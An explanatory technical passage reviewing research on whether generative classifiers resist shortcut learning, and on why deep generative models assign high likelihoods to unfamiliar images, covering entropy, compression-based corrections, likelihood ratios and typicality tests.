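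The large drop in in-distribution accuracy makes this conclusion less certain, because the last row may partly reflect a greater tendency to label comments toxic. The choice of discriminative network also matters almost as much as the training objective. The text encoder in the main comparison reached 53.3% with standard training, nearly 18 points more than the autoregressive network trained to model only p(y|x).

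Li and colleagues also looked at pictures of blond people that the model generated from the same starting noise at different points in training on CelebA. By the end, the noise produced a blond man, which suggests that the model had come to link hair colour and gender less closely. Classification didn't depend on picture quality, though, since accuracy had already reached 90% when the pictures still had obvious flaws. One can even make the pictures arbitrarily bad without changing any labels, by mixing each class's distribution with the same unrelated distribution. This shrinks the difference between p(x|cat) and p(x|dog), but whichever was larger stays larger.

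### A case simple enough to solve

Li and colleagues also studied artificial data for which the classifier's weights can be worked out by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The spurious feature equals y × B with probability 0.9 and −y × B otherwise. We will take its size, B, to be 1.
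- The 1,024 noise features have mean 0 and don't depend on the label.

Their generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis, a modern form of Fisher's method. It gives each class a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean, μ₊ or μ₋, and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and applies Bayes' rule. With equal priors, this amounts to adding up the features with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

and choosing +1 if the total is positive. Within each class, the features here are independent of one another. With enough data, the weight of each feature is therefore just the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. For the spurious feature, the means are +0.8 and −0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

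| Feature | Difference between means | Variance within a class | Weight | Spurious weight as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, σ = 0.15 | 2 | 0.0225 | 88.9 | 0.05 |
| Core, σ = 0.6 | 2 | 0.36 | 5.56 | 0.8 |
| Spurious | 1.6 | 0.36 | 4.44 | |
| Noise | 0 | any | 0 | |

When σ is 0.15, the core feature is so reliable that the shortcut has almost no effect on the classifier's predictions. The classifier mislabels a minority example only if the core feature is more than six standard deviations from its mean. When σ is 0.6, the classifier labels 99.9% of the majority correctly but only 63% of the minority. Using the core feature alone would give 95.2% accuracy in both groups. The shortcut still raises overall in-distribution accuracy to 96.2%.

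A generative classifier relies more on features that vary less within a class, whether they are core features or shortcuts. It avoids a shortcut only if the core feature varies less within a class than the shortcut does.

Linear discriminant analysis also gives too much weight to this shortcut, because it assumes the spurious feature follows a bell curve when the feature takes only two values. By Bayes' rule, a feature that is right nine times out of ten should change the log-odds by log 9, or about 2.2, but here it changes them by 4.4. When σ is 0.6, a generative classifier with the correct distributions would label 84% of the minority correctly, compared with 63% for linear discriminant analysis and 95.2% for the core feature alone. A perfect discriminative classifier would make the same mistakes as this generative classifier, so any difference between the two approaches must come from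 imperfect learning.

Logistic regression, the discriminative method in this test, learns imperfectly and favours the shortcut. When a boundary can separate the training examples completely, training moves towards the one with the widest margin, which fits every example with the smallest possible weights. Memorising an example takes only a small weight because of the noise. With a noise variance of 0.36, the noise in each example is a vector of length √(1,024 × 0.36), or about 19, in a direction that hardly any other example shares. A weight of about 1/19 in that direction raises the example's score by 1. Logistic regression can therefore use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the few exceptions.

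The experiments supported this account. With σ at 0.15, the two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy, but only logistic regression did much worse on the minority. It kept substantial weight on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples, while linear discriminant analysis put almost none there with just 16. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and on the minority.

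To map out when each method wins, they varied the size of the shortcut and the variance of the noise, using 32 training examples. They called the resulting charts phase diagrams, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure. These are the main regions:

| Noise | Better in-distribution | Better on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Discriminative | Discriminative |
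| Moderate, with a fairly strong shortcut | Discriminative | Generative |
| High | Generative | Generative |

With little noise, logistic regression can't easily memorise the exceptions, so it has to learn the core feature. With a lot of noise, it overfits and does badly everywhere. With moderate noise, the shortcut keeps in-distribution accuracy high but lowers accuracy on the minority group. As the core feature becomes less reliable, the generative classifier depends more on the shortcut and the noise.

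Li and colleagues then matched their real datasets to these regions, putting Waterbirds and FMoW in the last row and CelebA and CivilComments in the middle one. Nobody can directly measure the size of the shortcut or the amount of noise in a photograph, so they based the match on which classifier had performed better. The diagrams therefore offer a possible explanation for the results but don't predict which approach will do better on a new dataset.

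### The opposite result

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, the group that compared text classifiers in 2025, returned to the question in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They found that generative classifiers relied on shortcuts more than discriminative ones did.

Their artificial data resembled those of Li and colleagues, with a spurious feature that predicted the correct label 90% of the time, but they objected to comparing linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression. Linear discriminant analysis uses an exact formula suited to data with bell-shaped distributions, while logistic regression is fitted by gradual adjustment, so comparing them tests two ways of fitting a model as well as two objectives. The objection is reasonable, although the shortcut in the earlier data was not bell-shaped, and logistic regression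 relied on it because of the margin its training favored, not because training stopped too soon.

Kasa and colleagues instead trained two neural networks by gradient descent: a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one, called MADE, with 18,440. MADE predicted each feature from the label and the features before it. The discriminative network had better overall and worst-group accuracy with every amount of training data. Adding noise features barely affected its accuracy but lowered the generative network's almost to chance. In a similar comparison of two small transformers, the discriminative one also did better.

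They next tested film reviews that the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 had rewritten as either Gen Z slang or mock Shakespeare. In the most extreme training set, 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative reviews were in mock Shakespeare. At test time, the style was random. The generative classifier, based on GPT-2, got almost nothing right in its worst group, while BERT, a discriminative encoder, got about 27% right in its worst group. BERT was also ahead when the training set had no link between style and sentiment, so shortcuts don't explain all of its lead. But the lead grew steadily as the link became stronger, which is better evidence that the shortcut hurt the generative classifier more.

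Finally, they tested CivilComments, the dataset on which Li and colleagues had found a generative advantage. The table shows worst-group accuracy, and its first three rows are for models trained from scratch.

| Model size | Discriminative (BERT) | Generative (GPT-2) | Pseudo-generative (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| 30.3 million | 43.3% | 27.1% | 52.9% |
| 120.4 million | 42.2% | 36.7% | 54.0% |
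| Pretrained | 44.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% |

The 0.0% on the hardest group, which Kasa and colleagues count as a complete failure, is probably not a case of shortcut learning. The small generative model's overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 score, which averages the two classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size, was 0.833. A program that called every comment harmless would get exactly the same scores, so the model had apparently not learned to recognise toxic comments at all, even by a shortcut. The larger models give a more informative comparison, and the generative classifier ranks last there too.

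### Why do the two studies disagree?

Several differences between the studies could matter:

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature in the artificial data | Two exact values | Two overlapping or separate bell curves |
| Noise features | 1,024 | 2 to 64 |
| Generative model of the artificial data | Exact formula | Network trained by gradual adjustment |
| Text models | From scratch | From scratch and pretrained |
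| How they chose the text model | Accuracy averaged equally over classes | F1 weighted by class size |
| Training settings for text | Several tried | One fixed set |
| In-distribution accuracy of the generative classifier on CivilComments | 79.8% | 88.3% to 90.0% |

In the artificial data, whether a generative classifier avoids the shortcut seems to depend mainly on how good its density model is. In Kasa and colleagues' data, the spurious feature has two peaks within each class, a large one where it agrees with the label and a small one where it doesn't. Their generative network models each feature with a single bell curve, so it can't represent both peaks and will tend to give the shortcut too much weight, as linear discriminant analysis does. More data can't correct this, which fits their finding that more data didn't fully solve the problem.

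That flaw does not explain why adding noise features lowered the network's accuracy almost to chance. Like irrelevant detail in a photograph, the noise should cancel out when the labels' likelihoods are compared, so the network must have mistakenly learned a different noise distribution for each label. Making the core feature more reliable also hardly helped the network, although the formula for linear discriminant analysis would have given that feature more weight. The experiment seems to show that a poorly fitted generative classifier is vulnerable to shortcuts. This is still relevant to photographs and comments, which have no exact formula and which every generative model fits imperfectly.

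On CivilComments, the two studies conflict most clearly in how they rank generative and pseudo-generative classifiers. Li and colleagues found worst-group accuracies of 61.4% for the generative classifier and 35.4% for the pseudo-generative one. With large models, Kasa and colleagues found the reverse, with 36.7% for the generative classifier and 54.0% for the pseudo-generative one. Architecture cannot explain the reversal, because each study used a single architecture for both classifiers. Neither can pretraining, because all these models were trained from scratch. Model size is also unlikely to explain it, because the generative classifier also scored lower at 30 million parameters.

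A more likely cause is how readily each classifier called a comment toxic. Weighted F1 depends mostly on the harmless comments, which are 89% of the total, so choosing models by this score favours caution about the toxic label, whereas averaging accuracy equally over the classes favours using it more readily. The prior may also have made the toxic label less likely. Kasa and colleagues write that they assumed equal priors, but their formula includes the probability of the label. If their program follows the formula, a comment must be almost eight times as probable under "toxic" as under "harmless" to be called toxic.

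The in-distribution accuracies support this explanation. Li and colleagues' generative classifier made about twice as many mistakes as Kasa and colleagues' but did far better on its worst group. One could test the explanation by adjusting each model's threshold for "toxic" until all the models had the same overall accuracy, then comparing how they do on their worst groups. Neither study reports this comparison. The difference could also come from training settings. Li and colleagues tuned theirs to improve the likelihood of the text, while Kasa and colleagues used a fixed learning rate of 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning but low for training a network from scratch.

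Kasa and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers fail because an example without the usual shortcut gets a low likelihood. But a low likelihood causes a mistake only if it is lower under the right label than under the wrong one. A Shakespearean rave review is improbable under the positive label because of its style and under the negative label because of its content. The model's choice of label depends on which mismatch lowers the likelihood more, and therefore on how well the model has learned both style and sentiment.

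### Other tests of shortcuts

Evidence against the generative approach had appeared before either study. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (*Chroma-VAE*, 2022) added a small blue square to 90% of CelebA's training images of blond people and to no others. They trained a variational autoencoder as a generative classifier and compared it with a discriminative network under three conditions.

| Test images | Discriminative | Generative |
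|---|---|---|
| Square on every blond person | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| No squares | 90.9% | 61.2% |
| Square on everyone who is not blond | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Both classifiers did very badly in the last row, but even a perfect one would have failed, because the square appeared only on blond people in the training images and so was conclusive evidence of blond hair. The second row is more informative. Without the squares, the discriminative network could still use hair colour fairly well, but the generative classifier lost 32 points. A missing square counts as evidence against "blond", and the autoencoder's model of hair was apparently too weak to outweigh it.

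Yang and colleagues got better results by using the generative model to isolate the shortcut. They split the autoencoder's hidden code into two parts and trained a classifier on the first. This training drew the information about the square into the first part, while the second still had to encode the rest of the face. They then discarded the classifier and trained a new one on the second part, which scored 87.2% when the squares were on the wrong people. As with Luo and colleagues' synthetic images, the generative model helped most when the final classification didn't rely on its likelihood.

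For diffusion models, Kasa and colleagues cite a 2025 study of synthetic brain scans by Stanley, Forkert and Wilms as one source of the growing belief that generative classifiers resist shortcuts. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader set of changed conditions, with less favourable results. It used Stable Diffusion to generate images of ImageNet objects with gradually increasing snow or in an increasingly cartoonish style. On about 12,000 of these images, the diffusion classifier built on DiT lost an average of 10.6 points of accuracy, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for one pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The diffusion classifier fell further behind as the changes became stronger.

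This test was only an indirect test of shortcuts, because the images were not grouped by a known spurious feature, and it covered only two kinds of change. But snow and drawing style don't change what the object is, so a classifier that relied mainly on core features should have stayed accurate on both.

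## Why do generative models give high likelihood to images unlike their training data?

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using p(x) to flag inputs on which a network may be wrong. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether deep generative models are good enough for this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and computed likelihoods for SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). They repeated the test with FashionMNIST (grey pictures of clothes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

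| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Unfamiliar images | The same unfamiliar images, with a Glow trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) | 2.06 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) | 1.26 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the house numbers in SVHN a much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. The gap was 1.07 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. Likelihoods were shifted upwards across the whole SVHN collection, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. Even the photographs that the model had trained on, at 3.39 bits per dimension, were less likely than the house numbers.

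The same thing happened with RealNVP (another flow), PixelCNN (an autoregressive model) and a variational autoencoder. A Glow trained on celebrity portraits also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to portraits, and one trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. But the effect goes in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as it should.

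Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference, and SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The flow's log-likelihood has two parts, the noise density and the correction for stretching. The noise density was slightly lower for SVHN, but the correction more than offset this. However, a version of Glow whose correction is the same for every image still gave SVHN the higher likelihood.

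### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

Their own explanation starts by approximating log p(x) near the average image x₀ with a quadratic curve. If the training distribution p* and another distribution q both have x₀ as their mean, the constant and linear terms cancel, leaving

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[ C (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ]

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two distributions, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. At the top of a hill, the second derivatives are negative. Data that vary less than the training data then stay closer to the top and get a higher average likelihood.

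For the version of Glow with constant stretching, the right-hand side becomes

(1/2σ²) (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels, summed over all pixel positions. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the flow's noise distribution. Since squares can't be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network has learned, which would explain why training longer or averaging several models changed so little. Nalisnick and colleagues also reduced the variance of both datasets by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose as predicted.

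Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and the training data follow it exactly. The log density is then −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant. The average squared length ‖x‖² is 3,072 for the training data, but only 768 for data with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The second dataset therefore scores (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats higher on average (nats are like bits, but use natural logarithms). Its points lie closer to the peak of the density than practically any training example. For this reason, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether a likelihood is typical of the training data instead of whether it is high.

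Besides the variance of individual pixels, likelihood depends on how pixels vary together, which the three-channel formula leaves out. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 on two artificial datasets. In one, every picture is a single random colour, and in the other, every pixel value is random. Each pixel has the same mean and variance in both datasets, but the single-colour pictures got the highest likelihoods of any dataset and the random-pixel pictures got the lowest.

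Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, object that the quadratic approximation treats the model as a single bell curve, although real datasets contain separate clusters. They replaced the flow's single bell curve of noise with several, one for each kind of image. For a Glow trained only on trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST, this raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680. Training on sneakers alone with a single bell curve gave 1,595, so the improvement did not come only from making the training data more uniform. The method also lowered the likelihood of SVHN for models trained on CIFAR-10, but Kamoi and Kobayashi used only small subsets of each dataset because a full dataset would need many clusters.

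### Low entropy, high likelihood

A more general explanation uses entropy. The entropy of a distribution q, written H(q), is the average of −log q(x) over its own samples, and it measures how unpredictable those samples are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply a standard identity to the average log-likelihood that a model p gives to data from q:

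E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log (q(x)/p(x))] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The divergence KL(q‖p) measures how badly the model fits the new data, which is the quantity a detector needs. The entropy depends only on the data. Predictable data have low entropy, so they can get a higher average log-likelihood than the training data even if the model fits them much worse.

In the normal example, halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by 2,129 nats and raises the divergence from 0 to 977 nats. The difference between these two changes is 1,152 nats, as before.

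The identity also gives a rough idea of how badly the CIFAR-10 model fits SVHN. A Glow trained on SVHN encodes house numbers at 2.06 bits per dimension, and since a divergence can't be negative, their entropy is at most 2.06. The CIFAR-10 model takes 2.39, so its divergence from SVHN must be at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. Its likelihoods don't show this poor fit because house numbers are so much more predictable than photographs.

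These are averages, but a detector has to classify individual images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show that a random unfamiliar image has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − s²/m², where m is the average gap in log-likelihood and s² is the sum of the two variances. In the normal example, m is 1,152 and s² is 1,632, so the unfamiliar input has the higher likelihood at least 99.8% of the time.

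Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure how much of the SVHN result is due to entropy, which is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. They also say that poor fit probably plays a part. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every SVHN image a density of zero, and the divergence would be infinite.

If low entropy raises the likelihood of house-number images, making them less predictable should lower it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested this by adding random noise to the SVHN images but not to the CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from near 0 to near 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. This is too little noise to hide a digit, so the model's ranking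 of the two datasets depends on fine pixel detail that people barely notice.

A real detector doesn't know which images are unfamiliar and need the noise. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, estimates this with a separate network, a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet:

1. It stores the network's features for every training image.
2. For a new image, it finds the highest similarity λ between the image's features and any stored ones.
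3. It adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), so the least familiar images get the most noise.
4. It computes the flow's likelihood for the noisy image.

This raised AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. But the similarity λ alone scored 0.995, and giving the flow only the noise, without the image, scored 0.994. The flow's likelihood evidently measured, indirectly, how much noise the other network had set.

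Kim and Yoon argue that the flow can still help when the similarity is less reliable. They simulated this case with random similarity values that had an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC to 0.82. But the flow's unaltered likelihood scored 0.997 on the same pair, so adding the poorly chosen noise made detection worse than using the likelihood alone.

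### Blurry pictures and cartoons

Diffusion models also give higher likelihoods to simple images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images to which these models give the highest likelihoods. Diffusion models often add a little fresh noise at each step of generating a picture. Their sampler stops adding it once the picture reaches a chosen noise level, which steers the picture towards a region of high likelihood. On CIFAR-10, they compared the sampler's pictures with 512 ordinary samples that continued from the same noisy image, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood.

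The high-density pictures were unrealistic. When the sampler stopped adding noise early, it produced nearly blank images. Stopping somewhat later gave cartoon-like drawings, and stopping near the end gave blurry pictures. This happened with models of faces, churches and ImageNet objects, although the training data contained no cartoons. A diffusion model's most probable images are therefore ones it almost never generates.

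Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and that stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 pictures, those with smaller PNG files had higher log-likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. Six in seven of these pictures were artificially blurred, which both shrinks the file and raises the likelihood, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

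*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) traces the influence of complexity in diffusion models mainly to the lowest noise levels. This may be related to why diffusion classifiers improved when Clark and Jaini gave those levels less weight. The effect also occurs outside images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that smoothing recordings of brain activity raised their likelihood, most of all at the strongest setting, and that recordings with completely flat channels also had high likelihoods.

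### Subtracting the file size

In 2019, Serrà and colleagues found that flows and autoregressive models tend to give higher likelihoods to images with smaller compressed file sizes. In one test, they averaged images of pure noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. Across their twelve datasets, likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed file size at −0.90 to −0.96. File size alone was slightly worse than Glow's likelihood at detecting SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083.

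Their remedy is to subtract the complexity of the image:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits, and both terms are divided by the number of values in the image. A high S means the image is probably unfamiliar. A simple image has a short file, so little is subtracted and S is high unless the model encodes the image in even fewer bits than the compressor does.

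The score is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that describes x in L(x) bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−L(x)), so S compares the trained model with a general-purpose model r of all images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why this helps:

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

The entropy of the new data cancels. The remainder still depends on how well the compressor fits that data, so the correction does not measure unfamiliarity alone.

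The next table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction. The compressor is FLIF, a modern image format.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, before | Glow, after | PixelCNN++, before | PixelCNN++, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
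| Celebrity portraits | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The correction works very well on simple images but poorly on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of mostly different objects. Some of CIFAR-100's animals and vehicles overlap with CIFAR-10's classes, so no detector could be expected to reach an AUROC of 1. Even Glow's 0.736 is probably too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the model's training images. In the same comparison, the corrected score "detected" CIFAR-10's own test images with an AUROC of 0.618.

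The choice of compressor can also matter a lot. With PNG instead of FLIF, Glow's AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.950 to 0.787. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, FLIF gave 0.997 and JPEG2000 gave 0.493, no better than guessing.

### Cancelling the background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu et al., 2019) attributes the high likelihoods to the background. In a FashionMNIST image, most of the likelihood comes from the black pixels around the clothes, and the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. MNIST digits are thin and leave even more of the image black, which would explain their high likelihood.

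They found a similar problem in an autoregressive model of bacterial DNA. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which varies widely between bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a species is new.

Their remedy divides each input into a background part and a meaningful part, and assumes that the two are independent. They train one model on the original data and a second, the background model, on data in which they have replaced a fraction of the values at random, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements damage shapes and distinctive sequences but leave general statistics mostly intact. If both models handle the background equally well, it cancels in

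log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low result indicates an unfamiliar input. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN it rose from 0.095 to about 0.93. Maps of the individual pixels showed the black areas dominating the plain likelihood and the clothes dominating the ratio.

The DNA test was more realistic. The familiar data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar data from 60 classes discovered after 2016, all cut into pieces of 250 letters. The method raised AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. It detected unfamiliar classes more easily when they were genetically further from the familiar ones.

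The method also needs some unfamiliar data to choose the fraction of values to replace. For the SVHN test, Ren and colleagues used grey versions of CIFAR-10 images, and for the DNA test, they used bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They report that simulated unfamiliar data can be used when no real examples are available.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

These corrections treat the model as a black box. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined what happens inside a flow. Each layer of RealNVP hides part of the image, often every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern, and transforms the hidden pixels using the visible ones:

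new value = (hidden value + t) × exp(s)

A network computes the shift t and the scale s from the visible pixels. A larger s raises the likelihood through the stretching correction, but it also magnifies the shifted values, and large final values lower the likelihood. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only where −t is close to the hidden value, so the likelihood is high when the network can predict hidden pixels from visible ones.

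Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the network can make good predictions without recognising anything. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on pictures of clothes predicted hidden pixels as accurately in handwritten digits as in clothes. The predictions are easiest in large patches of one colour, which fits the findings about backgrounds and file size. The flow's noise values still showed the outline of the original digit, which also suggests that the flow transformed the picture without encoding what it contained.

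They next hid the whole top or bottom half of each image, so neighbouring pixels could no longer help predict the hidden ones. The first layer predicted the missing half badly, as expected. But later layers predicted the missing halves of digits almost perfectly, even though the flow had been trained only on images of clothes. They could do this because each layer had stored information about one half of the image in the other half, where the next layer could use it. This works for any image, including kinds that were not in the training data.

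Flows have enough capacity to separate datasets by likelihood, but ordinary training doesn't require them to. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated them easily. They also proved that for any bounded density, another density exists that has the same value on every training image and is as high as one likes on any chosen set of unfamiliar images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the design of the network largely determines which kind it learns.

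That suggests changing the design to make copying pixels harder, by forcing each layer's predictions through a narrow bottleneck. With this change, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits a lower likelihood than clothes, but one trained on celebrity portraits still gave SVHN house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than portraits.

Kirichenko and colleagues got better results by training flows on features from EfficientNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels. The AUROC was close to 1 for flows trained on SVHN or portraits, and 0.73 for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. The features already described the content of the images, so the improvement depended on what a discriminative classifier had learned. Flows also behaved as hoped on tabular data, where each value tends to be meaningful by itself. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood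 Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) likewise treats the problem as rare in such data.

### How much of the likelihood is local?

*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) measured how much a model gains from using more than nearby pixels. It compared a full autoregressive model, which can use all the earlier pixels in an image, with a local one that can use only those up to three rows or columns away. The local model generated images with plausible texture but no recognisable objects. The table gives bits per dimension for models trained on CIFAR-10.

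| Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Celebrity portraits | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Access to the rest of the image saved 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 400 bits out of 10,000, and saved none on house numbers. A model can therefore reach a good likelihood with almost no information about objects, and a small improvement in likelihood may represent most of what it has learned about them.

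The comparison leads to another likelihood ratio, which uses the local model in place of the compressor or background model. Subtracting the local model's log-likelihood from the full model's removes the contribution of features that all pictures share. This raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, from 0.602 to 0.949 for celebrity portraits, and from 0.074 to 1.000 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

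The size of the local window needs some care, because the two models become identical as the window grows, which makes the ratio uninformative. Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 because it shares classes with CIFAR-10, so their results don't show whether the ratio would work on the similar photographs where the complexity correction failed.

### When the unfamiliar images are more complex

Most of these remedies were designed for unfamiliar images that are simpler than the training data. Kim and Yoon used a flow called ResFlow to test a complexity correction and a likelihood ratio on both simpler and more complex unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC results.

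| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |
| Celebrity portraits | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 |

In the fourth row, the plain likelihood detects clothes almost perfectly, partly because clothes are more complex than digits. Both corrections remove that advantage and do worse than guessing. The original failure also depends on the model. In the third row, ResFlow detects MNIST digits fairly well without any correction, while Glow had given them a higher likelihood than clothes.

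*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises existing remedies for reducing the model to one or a few numbers based on its overall likelihood. With so little information, a detector can easily confuse an unfamiliar image with one that is merely simple or complex. Someone who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar image to expect can't safely choose between the plain likelihood and a corrected one.

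## Would a perfect density model detect unfamiliar inputs?

All of these corrections start from the likelihoods of imperfect models. Even a perfect model of CIFAR-10, one that gave every image its true density under the training distribution, might still need them, because high density doesn't guarantee high probability. The probability of a small region is its density times its volume, and in thousands of dimensions volumes vary so much that the densest region may produce practically no samples.

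### Dense regions that almost never produce a sample

The earlier example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, is densest at the origin, but its samples lie about √3,072, or 55.4, units from it, practically all between 53 and 58. The table compares thin shells around the origin with the shell at 55.4.

| Distance from the origin | Density | Volume of the shell | Probability of a sample there |
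|---|---|---|---|
| 27.7 | e^1152 times higher | e^2129 times smaller | e^977 times lower |
| 50 | e^286 times higher | e^316 times smaller | e^30 times lower |
| 60 | e^264 times lower | e^244 times larger | e^20 times lower |

If such a distribution describes pictures and its mean is a plain grey image, plain grey is the most likely image, yet the samples look like noise. Nalisnick and colleagues saw something similar in a real model. Of all the images they tried on their model of clothing images, an all-black one had the highest density, but they never saw the model generate one.

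The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. Formally, a sequence of N inputs is typical if

| −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy of the distribution and ε is a small tolerance. In other words, the average log-likelihood has to be close to what the distribution's own samples usually get. As N grows, the probability that a sequence of samples passes approaches 1. One input with thousands of independent values behaves much like a long sequence, so the definition can also apply to a single image. For the standard normal, it becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, where d is the number of dimensions. This describes a shell at a distance of √d and leaves out the origin because its density is too high.

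### A test for batches of inputs

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues turned this definition into a detector. It takes a batch of M inputs from the same source and works as follows:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M familiar images that the model has not trained on, and measure how far each batch's average is from H.
3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these gaps fall below it.
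4. Flag a new batch if its gap is larger than the threshold.

The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a collection of pictures of letters.

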